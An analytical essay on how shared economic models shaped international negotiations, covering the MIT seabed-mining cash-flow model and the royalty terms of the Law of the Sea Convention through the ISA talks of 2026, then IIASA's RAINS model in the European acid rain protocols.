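Koh's September text let companies choose between a royalty alone, which rose in steps from 7.5% to 14%, and a royalty of 2% to 6% plus a share of profits that rose from 40% to 80%. He set the portion of profits attributed to mining at 40%, following a compromise by Jens Evensen, a Norwegian minister. Using the MIT model, he calculated that the royalty alone would bring the Authority $740 million and the mixed system $1.1 billion, and that either would leave the company an internal rate of return of about 15%.

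Both totals assume that the mine produces for 25 years, as in the MIT model, although the contract Koh proposed lasted only 20. He had wanted to change this assumption but explained that there had been no time. At his rates, the royalty on yearly revenue of $258 million brings in $560 million over 20 years. It reaches $740 million only if the company pays the top rate for five more years. Koh disclosed the problem in a sentence, so a careful reader could allow for it, but the royalty total was still about a third too high. The extra years barely affected the IRR, because income that far in the future has little weight in it.

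This difference in weight also helps explain how Koh could please both sides. He estimated that his terms would bring the Authority about $300 million more than Evensen's, with almost no effect on the company's IRR. Much of the extra money would arrive late in the mine's life. At a discount rate of 15%, a dollar due in the thirteenth year of production is worth 8 cents at the start of the project. Koh measured the company's position by its IRR, which gives late payments little weight, but added up the Authority's dollars without discounting them. Discounted at 10%, the $1.1 billion is worth roughly $200 million.

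The late payments were therefore a joint gain only if the developing countries were patient enough. Some of them had wanted the bonus to get the Enterprise started early, and a royalty in the 1990s would not do that.

### The payment schedule in the Convention

The group went on bargaining for more than a year. In 1979, according to a UN plenary record, Paul Engo, whose committee oversaw Koh's group, reported a revised text on the financial terms to the full conference. That August, Sebenius, who served in the US delegation, and Antrim circulated an informal paper analysing a new Norwegian proposal, and the US delegation prepared its own expanded analysis of the mixed system. By then American officials and MIT modellers were doing some of the conference's calculations on other parties' proposals.

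Annex III, Article 13 of the 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea sets out the result. A company pays $500,000 to apply and then $1 million a year until production starts. After that, it chooses between two systems. The first is a royalty alone, at 5% of the value of the metal for ten years and 12% afterwards. The second is a mixed system, with a lower royalty plus a share of the company's attributable net proceeds.

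| Mixed system | Until the company recovers its costs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Royalty on the value of the metal | 2% | 4% |
| Share of profits, on the part that gives a return below 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Share of profits, on the part that gives a return of 10% to 20% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Share of profits, on the part that gives a return of 20% or more | 50% | 70% |

The "return" in this table is the year's attributable net proceeds divided by the company's development costs for the mining part of its operation, whereas the IRR covers the whole life of a mine.

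Suppose a company spent $100 million on that part and has attributable net proceeds of $25 million in an early year, a 25% return. The Authority takes 35% of the first $10 million, 42.5% of the next $10 million and 50% of the last $5 million, which comes to $10.25 million. If the proceeds are only $5 million, the Authority takes $1.75 million. In a year with no profit, it gets only the royalty.

This makes the payment a contingent term, as do two further provisions. The higher rates begin only after the company has recovered its development costs, plus 10% annual interest on the unrecovered balance, so a mine that recovers its costs slowly stays on the lower rates for longer. In any year when the 4% royalty would push the return below 15%, the royalty falls back to 2%.

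A government that expected rich mines could look forward to 70% of the highest profits, and one that expected poor mines could take comfort in the lower rates. The system could also work if the MIT baseline was wrong. For example, if nickel prices turned out a quarter lower than the model assumed, the payments would fall too.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the Authority has to know what the company really earned. A company can hide its profit by selling its metal cheaply to its own subsidiary. Koh's drafts therefore required companies to use the prices that unrelated firms would pay each other, and independent accountants to check those prices. Koh wrote that he hoped "the bucket will not leak" with these changes.

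Some assumptions did become part of the treaty. The attributable part of a company's net proceeds depends on the ratio of its mining costs to its total costs, which was the industrialised countries' method. For a company that mainly produces nickel, copper and cobalt, the three metals sold by the simulated plant in the MIT baseline, this part can't fall below 25%. That floor is closer to the industrialised countries' 20% than to Koh's 40%. The Convention lets the Authority set a corresponding floor later for plants that also sell manganese, so the drafters did notice that the baseline left out this case.

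### Whether the model produced the agreement

The best evidence for the model's influence is how the timing of the payments changed. Governments first demanded cash at signing but ended with charges that start low and rise, and Koh said the reason was the effect on the IRR. Delegates could have done that calculation themselves, but it was meaningful only for a hypothetical mine with agreed costs and prices, which the MIT team provided.

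The model did much less to settle the level of the payments. Choosing between the 20% and 60% figures for attributable net proceeds, Koh wrote that neither method was more logical and that the answer had to be a political compromise. He defended an IRR of 15% as "the golden mean", a figure that international finance commonly accepted. Both choices came from outside the model, as did the decision to let companies choose between two payment systems, which gave the Soviet Union its royalty and the West its share of profits.

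Koh's skill is therefore a serious rival explanation. He wrote the drafts on his own responsibility, left the percentages blank in May while delegations argued about concepts, and filled them in only in September. He said openly that rich countries would call a 15% return too low and poor countries would call it too high. Engo praised him for this because he thought a text both sides disliked would make them negotiate in earnest. But without common figures, Koh would have found it harder to explain why his compromise was reasonable. His method and the MIT model probably depended on each other, and one case can't separate their effects.

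Other parts of the treaty may also have made the financial terms easier to settle. Kikugawa describes how the United States first wanted a narrow conference but accepted a broad one in 1970. It expected to win freedom of navigation for its ships in return for concessions elsewhere, especially on seabed mining. A government making that trade can accept a higher royalty than its mining companies would like. The American offer of $335 million was more than twice the EEC's, although both had mining companies to protect. The Americans' wider interests could explain the gap, as could their greater familiarity with a model that put the return at 18%.

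The other negotiating groups under Engo's committee give a rough comparison. Engo himself led the group on the Authority's governing Council. It had no model, and in May 1978 he reported that the dispute over voting needed political decisions that the parties were not ready to make. Frank Njenga of Kenya chaired the group on the system of mining, which made real progress without a model of a mine's profits, though it did have a panel of experts on limiting production. So a model was not necessary for progress. The comparison is also unfair to Engo's group, because governments can compromise on a royalty rate much more easily than on a veto. The pattern fits Sebenius's doubts about using models in clashes of basic values.

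Some participants never accepted that the exercise was sensible. Engo objected to more than the "fictitious data". He thought the industrialised countries, having failed to get a veto in the Council, were seeking protection in ever more detailed rules. He also thought that only an Authority with real mines to regulate could write such rules well. Koh expected the Group of 77 to ask why his safeguards against low profits protected companies and not the Authority. He answered that he had already raised the Authority's rates above Evensen's.

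Later events gave some support to the delegates who had cited the Alaska pipeline. The 1994 Agreement on seabed mining replaced most of Article 13's figures with general principles before any company had paid the Authority a royalty based on those figures.

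## How changed inputs change the bargain, seabed mining since 1982

Nyhart's group at MIT overturned its own 1978 figures. It reworked its model of a mine with new engineering studies and industry data, and published the result fourteen months after governments signed the Convention. *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 1984) put the capital cost at $1,121 million, more than twice the earlier figure, and the IRR at 9.21%, about half the earlier one. The economic analysis came from a master's thesis of May 1981, so the lower estimate existed at MIT well before the signing.

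### Half the return

The two returns are comparable only if both treat inflation in the same way. Nyhart and colleagues worked in constant 1980 dollars, so 9.21% is a real return, one that excludes inflation. The 1978 baseline keeps income and operating costs flat in every year of production, so its 18.14% is close to a real return too. However, the 1978 mine borrows at 10%, which looks like a bank rate that includes inflation, while the 1984 mine borrows at 5%. A lower interest rate would have raised the 1978 return a little, so the true fall was probably slightly larger than the difference between the two figures.

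| | 1978 baseline | 1984 base case |
|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $493 million | $1,121 million |
| Yearly operating cost | $100 million | $217 million |
| Yearly income from nickel, copper and cobalt | $258 million | about $400 million |
| Nickel price per pound | $2.00 | $3.75 |
| Nickel and copper content of the nodules | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| IRR | 18.14% | 9.21% |

The run that gives 9.21% uses slightly higher costs, $1,141 million and $223 million. General inflation accounts for perhaps a third of the rise in capital cost, since most of the 1978 data dated from 1975 and 1976. Annual income rose by about $140 million, but operating costs rose by almost as much, so the company had to recover more than twice the capital from a yearly surplus that had barely grown.

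The 1984 base case uses 1.29% nickel and 1.09% copper, a combined grade close to the 2.4% that several delegations had urged on Koh. It also uses the higher metal prices that he had thought possible. Both sides were partly right, but neither had foreseen the costs.

The return also depends on when the analyst starts counting costs. Nyhart and colleagues ignored everything the companies had spent before 1981, following the usual principle that past spending should not affect a decision about the future. The IRR was 7.44% if they counted every cost from the start of the project in 1970, and 11.01% if they ignored all spending up to the final decision to build. The 1978 baseline counted research and exploration from the beginning, so 7.44% may be the fairer figure to compare with 18.14%.

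To show how uncertain the results were, the team changed several inputs at once. An upside case, with costs 25% lower and rising metal prices, returned 21.96%. A downside case, with higher costs, several delays, less ore and the treaty's payments, returned minus 6%. Its cash flow was positive only in the final year, when the company recovered its working capital and sold its equipment. The team presented the downside case as a measure of how bad things could get, without saying how likely it was. Changing one input at a time gave a narrower range of returns.

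| Change from the 1984 base case | IRR |
|---|---|
| None | 9.21% |
| Payments under the draft treaty | 8.19% |
| Two-year delay just before production | 6.64% |
| Operating costs 25% higher | 5.49% |
| Revenue 25% lower | 2.74% |
| Revenue 25% higher | 13.91% |
| Average metal prices of 1980 | 14.51% |

The second row uses the payment rates in Article 13, which lowered the company's return by about one percentage point. Metal prices mattered far more. Most of the gain in the last row comes from cobalt, which averaged $25 a pound in 1980, compared with $5.63 in the base case.

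Payments to the Authority totaled about $437 million over the life of the mine. Koh had expected $1.1 billion from his own version of the mixed system. The comparison is rough because the terms and the dollars differ, but the delegates had designed for this kind of fall.

Other American estimates were more pessimistic. *An Economic Analysis Of A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture* (1982), a Texas A&M University study, put the gross investment at almost $1.5 billion and the IRR at about 7%. It called this unsatisfactory and mining unlikely unless a company needed the metal for its main product or the country needed it for strategic reasons. Hillman (1985), of the US Bureau of Mines, found after-tax returns of only 7.38% and 6.63% in *Mining Deep Ocean Manganese Nodules*. The agreement among the studies is less impressive than it looks because Nyhart's team drew extensively on cost studies by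 three government consultants, one of whom, John Flipse, worked at Texas A&M.

### Principles in place of numbers

President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Convention. His objections included limits on seabed production, rules that would force companies to transfer technology, and a voting system that he thought gave the United States too little weight. According to Nyhart and colleagues, the American mining consortia also worried about technology transfer and production limits, as well as the financial terms, limits on mine sites, and uncertainty about how the Authority would behave.

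The MIT model could quantify only part of that list. The financial terms lowered the return by one point, and the team represented the uncertainty about the Authority as two-year delays. It left the other three concerns out of its scenarios, so a negotiator who read the 8.19% as the cost of the treaty would have missed most of what the companies feared.

American companies also had an alternative to mining under the treaty. In 1980 Congress passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act, which lets the United States license its own companies to mine in international waters. The levy at the time came to 0.75% of the metal's market value, because it was 3.75% of an "imputed value" that the law defined as a fifth of market value. The 1984 base case includes this levy, so the gap between 9.21% and 8.19% is the difference between mining under American law and mining under the treaty.

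Other industrialised countries also hesitated to ratify, and in 1990 the UN Secretary-General began consultations on changing the seabed rules. The resulting Agreement of 1994 removed the production limits and the compulsory transfer of technology. Section 8 of its annex struck out the payment schedule in paragraphs 3 to 10 of Article 13 and put principles in its place:

- The system must be fair to both the contractor and the Authority, and simple enough to administer and check.
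- Rates must be within the range that land-based mines pay for the same or similar minerals.
- The Authority should consider a royalty, or a royalty combined with a share of profits.
- If the Authority later revises the system, the changes apply to an existing contract only if the contractor chooses them.

The United States signed the 1994 Agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the Convention.

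Replacing numbers with principles was sensible when nobody was about to mine and the last set of numbers had aged badly, but it also postponed the argument. The principle about land-based mines isn't a single figure that anyone could look up, as the chair of the International Seabed Authority's working group on finance explained in the *Briefing Note for the open-ended informal working group of the Council* (2019). Royalties on land typically run from 4% to 6%, but governments apply them to different things, including gross sales, net sales and the value of ore at the mine. In the newer MIT model, a royalty of 6% on the gross value of the metal is equivalent to 14.2% of the price of the nodules, so the same payment is at the top of the land-based range by one measure and far above it by the other.

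### Four models of the same mine

When the ISA took up payments again in the 2010s, its secretariat commissioned a new model from another MIT group, the Materials Systems Laboratory. This time the African Group, which speaks for African states at the ISA, and a Chinese university also had models, and Germany's economics ministry had published an analysis in 2016. All four described a mine that collects 3 million dry tonnes of nodules a year and used the same discounted cash flow method as the 1978 model.

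The African Group and the Chinese team gave very different advice on royalties. The African Group calculated that a company paying a royalty of 2% for eight years and 4% afterwards would earn an internal rate of return of 27%, and that even a 20% royalty would leave it a high return. The Chinese team calculated a return of 17% with a constant 2% royalty and concluded that the rate should not be higher. Their interests also differed. China sponsors several seabed contractors, while many African countries mine cobalt or manganese on land and would face new competition.

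The ISA's Council asked for a comparison of the four models, and the MIT group, which had built one of them, carried it out. *Financial Regimes for Polymetallic Nodule Mining* (Kirchain, Field and Roth, 2019) reports the comparison. The group had no access to the other teams' programs, so it sent each team a questionnaire, built substitutes for the African and Chinese models, and checked each substitute against at least two published results. It then replaced one assumption at a time with the MIT value to see how far the IRR moved.

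Two replacements brought the African Group's 27% down to 18.7%, close to the MIT group's own result.

The first was how quickly the mine would reach full capacity. The African Group assumed full capacity from the first day. The MIT group assumed 33% in the first year and 66% in the second, which means the company loses about one full year of output. At the African Group's prices that output is worth $2.9 billion, and the loss comes at the beginning, when income has the most weight in an IRR.

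The other was the value of the metal in a tonne of nodules, which was 11% lower in the MIT model, at $869 instead of $974. This lowers yearly income from $2.92 billion to $2.61 billion. Operating costs stay at $1.12 billion, so the yearly surplus falls by 17%. Construction costs contributed little to the disagreement, since both teams put total capital at about $4 billion.

The 11% hides a good deal, which becomes visible when one multiplies each team's metal content, recovery rate and price.

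| Value of recovered metal per dry tonne of nodules ($) | African Group | Chinese university | German ministry | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nickel | 183 | 142 | 198 | 284 |
| Copper | 74 | 58 | 76 | 67 |
| Cobalt | 193 | 118 | 44 | 99 |
| Manganese | 523 | 412 | 0 | 419 |
| Total (rounded) | 974 | 731 | 318 | 869 |

MIT's nickel price, $22,962 a tonne, was the highest of the four and more than 50% above the African Group's. Its cobalt and manganese prices were lower than the African Group's, so the differences partly cancel. Accepting all of MIT's figures except its nickel price would have cut the value of the nodules by 21%, and accepting only its nickel price would have raised it by 10%. The choice of reference therefore mattered, and the African Group had as much reason to question MIT's nickel price as MIT had to question the African Group's cobalt price.

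Kirchain and colleagues wrote that they used their own values "out of convenience" and did not claim that these were definitive. They also tested their model over ranges wide enough to include the African and Chinese assumptions, and found that a 20% change in metal prices moved the IRR by a little over four percentage points. But a reader who remembers only that 27% became 18.7% will think the African Group made mistakes. A comparison by someone who had not built any of the models would have avoided that impression, and could have started from each team's values in turn.

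With a constant 2% royalty, the Chinese model gave a return of 17.1% and the MIT model 18.1%. The results were close because differences in the models' assumptions happened to offset each other, so the agreement does not confirm either model. The Chinese team assumed cheaper equipment, lower operating costs and no slow start, which raise the return, but also less valuable nodules and a 17% value-added tax, which lower it.

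The comparison was still useful because it traced a dispute about whether mining is very profitable or barely profitable to five inputs: the value of the nodules, operating costs, capital costs, the length of the start-up, and the timing of construction spending. Delegates could argue about those inputs with evidence, but the comparison gave them no reason to prefer one team's forecast of the cobalt price.

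### Which profits the Authority can reach

One difference between the models was legal. The African, Chinese and German teams treated the mining ship and the metal plant on land as one business. The MIT group assumed that the Authority could collect money only from activities within its jurisdiction, meaning from the company that collects the nodules. The same dispute had arisen earlier over attributable net proceeds, and the 1994 Agreement had removed the 25% floor that used to limit the dispute.

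The choice doesn't affect a royalty on the value of the metal, because the Authority takes its percentage of the same market value either way. But it can greatly change what the Authority receives from a share of profits. Suppose the whole chain earns a profit of 500 in a year, of which the collector earns 200. A 15% share gives the Authority 75 if it covers the whole chain and 30 if it covers only the collector.

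Nobody sells nodules yet, so the split between collector and plant has to be calculated. In their later payment report, Kirchain and colleagues used the model to find the nodule price at which both businesses earn the same rate of return. This rule is reasonable for two independent companies, but a single owner of both could underprice the nodules to shift profit to the plant, as Koh had worried. For this reason, the ISA chair's note proposes tying the royalty to published metal prices, which protects the royalty but does much less to protect a share of profits.

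### The return a company must earn

The MIT group looked for the payment system that would bring the Authority the most money while leaving the contractor a satisfactory return, which required deciding what return was satisfactory. It started from about 15%, which it took as typical for mines on land, added something for the risks of a new industry, and examined systems that would leave the contractor 17%, 17.5% or 18%. In each recommended system below, the royalty rises after five years.

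| Contractor's IRR | Royalty, first five years | Royalty afterwards | Total paid to the ISA | Present value to the ISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 3% | 8% | $5.3 billion | $660 million |
| 17.5% | 2% | 6% | $4.0 billion | $490 million |
| 18% | 1% | 3.5% | $2.3 billion | $280 million |

Raising the company's return by one percentage point costs the Authority $3 billion, more than half of its income. If the trade-off were linear down to the 15% return that Koh defended in 1978, the Authority would collect more than $10 billion, but that is a rough assumption, and a company might refuse to mine on those terms. No one can yet observe what return a company needs, because no company has had to decide whether to build such a mine under the ISA's rules.

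The assumption then became harder to see. The chair's briefing note of June 2019 presented the 17% to 18% range as the model's threshold for "commercial viability", and its table of options included only systems that met it. A delegation that thought 16% was enough would have found no option there to support its case. The chair also wrote that a royalty of 8% in the later stage might be too high for a new industry, which counted against the option that paid the Authority most.

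The model did show joint gains within the limit the group had set. The company earns almost the same return under a flat 4% royalty as under a 2% royalty plus a 15% share of later profits, but the mixed system is worth nearly 30% more to the Authority in present value. As with Koh's terms, the gain comes mostly from later payments.

The five-year step is a weaker choice. Under Article 13, the higher rates began once a company had recovered its costs. The new royalty would rise after five years because the model puts cost recovery at about that point. A mine with a slow start would move to the higher rate before it had broken even, and one that broke even early would keep the low rate until the five years were up. The chair mentioned that other systems could use a trigger linked to financial performance. With a fixed date, the Authority need not audit anyone's accounts, and the note's argument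 that this should matter to a small regulator is fair.

The draft rules also provide for a review of the rates five years after the first commercial production. For contracts already in force, any change would apply only after a second period of production. The first miners would therefore keep terms based on the 2019 forecasts the longest, even though the Authority would by then have data on actual costs and prices.

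### Missing costs and doubtful prices

The MIT payment report counts the cost of environmental studies and monitoring, but states that it does not consider the costs that environmental damage imposes on others. It assumes that each mine contributes 1% of the value of its metal to an environmental fund, up to $500 million. The ISA chair called the 1% indicative, pending a real discussion of what the fund should cover. At the prices in the January comparison, a mine would reach the cap after about 17 years of full production and then stop paying into the fund.

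Leaving a loss out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero. Here the loss is hard to estimate, because much of the argument at the ISA is about whether anyone knows enough to write mining rules. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026), more than 40 governments, including Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom, oppose mining in international waters until scientists understand the risks better.

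Manganese is the largest uncertainty in the income estimates. It earned nothing in 1978, but it provides almost half of the nodules' value in the 2019 MIT model and more than half in the African Group's. A single mine of the assumed size would produce about 770,000 tonnes of pure manganese metal a year, a large addition to a small market. The MIT group assumed a lower price to allow for this, but it called its treatment of the market's reaction approximate and wanted a better one. If manganese earned 25% less than the group assumed, the nodules' value would fall by 12%, about as much as the gap between the MIT and African figures.

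The modellers presented versions in March and July 2018, changed the figures again by December, and updated the model in 2021 and 2022. But when the marine scientist Andrew Thaler examined it in March 2024, just before another round of talks, he found its manganese prices puzzling. Within days he reported on a newer version in *Updated financial model for deep-sea mining makes more sense, fewer dollars* (Thaler, 2024). It is a good sign that an outsider could check the prices, but less encouraging that he still found something to question six years after the ISA commissioned the model.

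### The talks in 2026 and the American alternative

The MIT model also obscured a problem with taxes by assuming that every contractor pays 25% of its profits to the state that sponsors it. In practice, some sponsors may tax their contractors lightly or not at all, although the Convention requires contractors to have comparable financial obligations. Delegates have responded by suggesting an equalisation measure, an extra payment to the Authority by contractors whose sponsors tax them little. This would shift the disagreement from the royalty rate to national tax law, because someone would have to decide what counts as a tax and whether a subsidy cancels it.

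The measure can't take effect until the ISA adopts its mining code, which it has not done. The Council met in Kingston from 13 to 24 July 2026, and Eco-Business reported the outcome under the title *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The ISA's annual session then closed without agreement on the code, according to dpa-AFX's *Tiefseebergbau* (2026). Two contractors, NORI and TOML, subsidiaries of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, have taken the ISA to the Seabed Disputes Chamber. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes these as the first contentious cases the chamber has heard.

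The same company has applied to the United States under the 1980 Act for permission to mine in international waters. The US ocean agency, NOAA, certified its exploration application, and on 30 September two conservation groups sued, arguing that the agency withheld documents the public needed to comment (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). In early November the company expected a decision on both its exploration licence and its commercial recovery permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). On 4 December a second firm, Deep Sea Minerals (2026), announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant.

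The United States has also begun to lease its own seabed. *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (Tomassoni, 2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres of federal waters, or about 19 cents an acre. These waters are outside the ISA's jurisdiction, and the leases are for exploration only. Still, the bid is evidence of what a company will pay today. The ISA does not auction its sites, so it has no comparable figure to check its models against.

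American licences change the bargain in Kingston more than any revised input has. At the January 2019 prices, the 2% and 6% royalties would cost a mine about $57 million a year at first and $172 million later. A company with only an American permit would owe the ISA neither. It can now expect some return without an ISA contract, a possibility that the choice of a minimum attractive return tacitly ruled out, so the ISA can't charge as much before the company leaves. How much less it can charge depends on legal risks that no cash-flow model includes, such as whether courts uphold the permits and whether other countries will let their firms buy the metal.

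## Agreeing on data before targets, the European acid rain model

The four teams that modelled a seabed mine for the ISA compared their inputs only after their results had conflicted. In the acid rain negotiations, European governments instead agreed on data about emissions, winds and soils before arguing over how much each country should cut.

Governments negotiated limits on acid rain under the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which countries on both sides of the Cold War signed in 1979. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and ammonia dissolve in clouds, and the wind can carry these gases far from the power stations, cars and farms that emit them. A 1985 agreement committed every signatory to the same 30% cut in sulphur, regardless of where the sulphur landed. IIASA's RAINS model could take this into account. *Acidification in Europe* (Alcamo, Amann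 and colleagues, 1988) described a version that dealt only with sulphur and ran on a personal computer.

### From a power station to a lake

RAINS calculates emissions first. In the version negotiators used in the late 1990s, the database divided the fuel burned in 38 regions of Europe into 22 categories and six economic sectors, according to *Integrated Assessment Modelling for the Protocol to Abate Acidification* (Amann, Bertok and colleagues, 1998).

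Scientists in EMEP, the convention's monitoring programme, then used atmospheric models and a network of measuring stations to work out where each country's emissions came down. They put the results in a table called a source-receptor matrix. As AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* explains, the table shows how much of a country's pollution falls on its own territory and how much goes abroad.

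RAINS then compares this deposition with the critical load, the largest yearly amount that an ecosystem can receive over the long run without significant harm. Soil formed from limestone neutralises acid readily, unlike soil formed from granite. Hordijk and Amann, two of the modellers, point out in *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (2007) that northern Europe is more sensitive than the south, and that the prevailing wind blows pollution towards the north-east.

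The last part of the model covers cost. For each country, IIASA ranked the available control measures from cheapest to most expensive per tonne. A user can choose emission levels and see the resulting damage and cost, or choose an environmental target and have the program find the cheapest cuts that meet it.

### The cheapest way to close a gap

Governments did not expect one treaty to eliminate the gap between current deposition and the critical load, so they chose a share of it to close.

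Let x_i be the emissions cut that country i makes, C_i(x_i) its cost, and a_ij the share of country i's emissions that lands in square j of a grid covering Europe. The program minimizes the total cost, Σ C_i(x_i). In every square, deposition must fall by Σ a_ij x_i, which must be at least the chosen share of the gap. No country can cut more than the listed measures can remove.

In an example with invented numbers, a lake can tolerate 10 units of acid a year and receives 30, so the gap is 20. Countries A and B each emit 100 units. A fifth of A's emissions land in the lake, and a tenth of B's. Cutting one unit of emissions costs 3 in A and 1 in B, and neither country can cut more than 80. Keeping a unit of acid out of the lake therefore costs 3 / 0.2 = 15 in A and 1 / 0.1 = 10 in B, so the cheapest plan cuts B's emissions by the full 80 units before cutting any of A's.

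| Plan | A cuts | B cuts | A pays | B pays | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cuts that close 60% of the gap | 40 | 40 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Cheapest cuts that close 60% | 20 | 80 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Cheapest cuts that close 50% | 10 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 110 |

The cheapest plan saves 20 compared with equal cuts. But under it A, which causes two-thirds of the lake's acid, cuts its emissions by a fifth, while B, which causes one-third, cuts its own by four-fifths. The choice of target also affects who pays, since raising it from 50% to 60% doubles A's bill and leaves B's unchanged.

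### Where the numbers came from

Governments supplied much of the data through national centres, where scientists chose ecosystems in their own countries and estimated the critical loads. A Finnish delegate who thought the critical loads for Finland too strict would therefore have had to argue with Finnish scientists. By 1999, 24 countries had submitted estimates, and the national centres had selected more than 1.3 million ecosystems. A coordination centre in the Netherlands combined the figures into one database. For countries that sent nothing, it applied the agreed method to published maps of soil and land use.

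IIASA estimated emissions from a European inventory and national information. Its modellers then went through each country's inputs with its experts in "bilateral reviews" and published the data online. Hordijk and Amann credit the trust in RAINS to this openness, to the researchers' mixed nationalities, and to IIASA's funding by scientific organisations in both East and West. They helped build the model, so they have reason to think well of it. But Lars Björkbom, who chaired the negotiating group, gave a compatible account at a meeting recorded in the Nordic Council of Ministers' *Workshop on future needs for regional air pollution strategies* (2000). He stressed that largely the same scientists and negotiators stayed involved over the years and learned from each other.

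Hordijk (1995), in *Integrated assessment models as a basis for air pollution negotiations*, distinguishes integrated assessment as a process from the model as a tool. The distinction matters for anyone who wants to repeat the European success, because the model is much easier to copy than the process, which took a decade of meetings.

RAINS was not the only model in the talks. Gonzalez (2001), in *Transboundary Air Pollution*, reviews two others, ASAM and CASM. ASAM was built at Imperial College London, but UNECE (1999), the UN body that runs the convention, notes that it used IIASA's cost curves, so it was not an independent check on costs.

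### What governments accepted in 1994 and 1999

Before the 1994 sulphur protocol, negotiators were heading for another equal cut, this time of 60%. According to Hordijk and Amann, they slowly came to accept, through calculations with RAINS, that targeted cuts would give more protection for less money. In 1992 the negotiators asked IIASA to analyse a range of scenarios. In one of them, 7% of ecosystems would receive more sulphur than their critical load, compared with 30% in 1990. With minor changes, this scenario became the basis of the protocol. Hordijk and Amann put the saving over equal cuts at several billion euros a year. National promises differed widely. Germany promised to cut its 1980 emissions by 83% by 2000 and Spain by 35%, while Britain promised 50% by 2000 and 80% by 2010.

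The target behind these figures was to close at least 60% of the gap in every square. Negotiators measured the gap between deposition in 1980 and the critical load of the "five-percentile" ecosystem, which is more sensitive than all but 5% of those in the square. Amann and colleagues later pointed out that this measure ignored the 5% that were more sensitive and the 94% that were less sensitive. A new estimate for one type of soil could change the target for a whole square, and therefore the cuts in several countries. For the next protocol, IIASA instead added up the excess acid across all the ecosystems in a square.

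Governments signed that protocol, named after Gothenburg, in 1999. It covered four pollutants together: sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides, ammonia, and volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which are vapours from fuels and solvents. Nitrogen oxides contribute to acid rain and also help to form ozone, so negotiating them alone would have been wasteful. In January 1999 the negotiators adopted a medium-ambition scenario called G5/2 as a non-binding guide. The table compares the cheapest plan in the revised G5/2 with the ceilings that countries then accepted for nitrogen oxides.

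| Nitrogen oxides, thousand tonnes a year | 1990 | Baseline for 2010 (existing policies) | Cheapest plan | Agreed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2,662 | 1,184 | 1,081 | 1,081 |
| United Kingdom | 2,839 | 1,186 | 1,181 | 1,181 |
| Sweden | 338 | 190 | 159 | 148 |
| Italy | 2,037 | 1,130 | 901 | 1,000 |
| France | 1,867 | 858 | 704 | 860 |
| Spain | 1,162 | 847 | 726 | 847 |
| Portugal | 208 | 177 | 144 | 260 |
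| Poland | 1,217 | 879 | 654 | 879 |
| Ukraine | 1,888 | 1,433 | 1,222 | 1,222 |
| All Europe | 23,396 | 14,567 | 12,884 | 13,975 |

Germany, the United Kingdom and Ukraine accepted ceilings identical to the model's figures, although the British had to do almost nothing extra to meet theirs. Sweden promised deeper cuts than the model's plan. France, Spain and Poland promised no more than IIASA expected them to achieve anyway, and they account for nearly half of Europe's shortfall. Portugal's ceiling let it emit 25% more than in 1990.

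The result for sulphur was even closer to the baseline. Existing policies would have cut European emissions by 62% between 1990 and 2010, and G5/2 would have cut them by 73%. Governments agreed on 63%. Across all four pollutants, IIASA estimated that G5/2 would cost about €8.4 billion a year more than existing policies and the agreed ceilings about €2.7 billion more, so governments agreed to roughly a third of the extra spending.

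These figures probably understate the influence of RAINS a little, because some of the "existing policies" in the 1999 baseline were commitments from earlier talks, including the 1994 protocol. But the figures suggest that the model helped governments more in dividing a cut than in deciding its size. Something similar happened when governments revised the Gothenburg Protocol in 2012. IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* reports that the new terms were expected to bring smaller improvements than negotiators had expected from fully carrying out existing national laws.

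### Choices that the data could not settle

After agreeing on the data about soils and winds, governments still had to decide what to aim for. RAINS minimised the total cost for Europe, an objective that many climate-economy models share, and counted a euro the same in Portugal as in Germany. Economists can defend this by arguing that a cheaper plan leaves more money to compensate the losers, but neither protocol set up such payments.

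The objective also affects early and late movers differently. A country that already has filters on its power stations has only expensive measures left, so the cheapest plan assigns much of the next round of cuts to countries that started late. Early movers can call this fair because they have already paid for their own cuts. Late movers can reply that early movers grew rich while polluting. Spain, which came to the issue late, mostly treated the sulphur talks as a constraint on its own policy.

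Concawe, the European oil industry's environmental research body, tested a different rule, under which no EU country had to take new measures costing more than 2,000 ECU (the forerunner of the euro) per tonne of nitrogen oxides or 4,000 ECU per tonne of ammonia. Concawe found that this limit made it impossible to close 50% of the gap in a very small number of squares. Oil companies have an interest in weaker targets, but the test raises a reasonable question about how much of the total bill came from a few very sensitive places.

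Cost estimates also depended on which measures and pollution sources IIASA included. Måns Lönnroth, who opened the 2000 workshop, complained that RAINS risked significantly overestimating costs and that this was creating resistance to tighter limits. IIASA had itself warned that its figures were upper limits. The workshop recommended adding non-technical measures, such as changes in how people travel, and structural changes in the economy. IIASA calculated that controls on ships in the Baltic, the North Sea and part of the Atlantic would lower the additional cost of a 50% gap closure by 2 billion ECU a year, or a quarter.

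The data were weaker in the East. IIASA projected that between 1990 and 2010 Poland's economy would grow by 81% and Ukraine's would shrink by 18%, but nobody could have forecast this with confidence soon after the collapse of communism. Latvia accepted a ceiling of 136,000 tonnes for VOCs, although IIASA put its 1990 emissions at 63,000 tonnes. Moldova's ceiling was also double IIASA's estimate for 1990. The most likely explanation is that these governments were counting emissions differently from IIASA, which would mean that not every country was working from the same data.

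### The current revision of the Gothenburg Protocol

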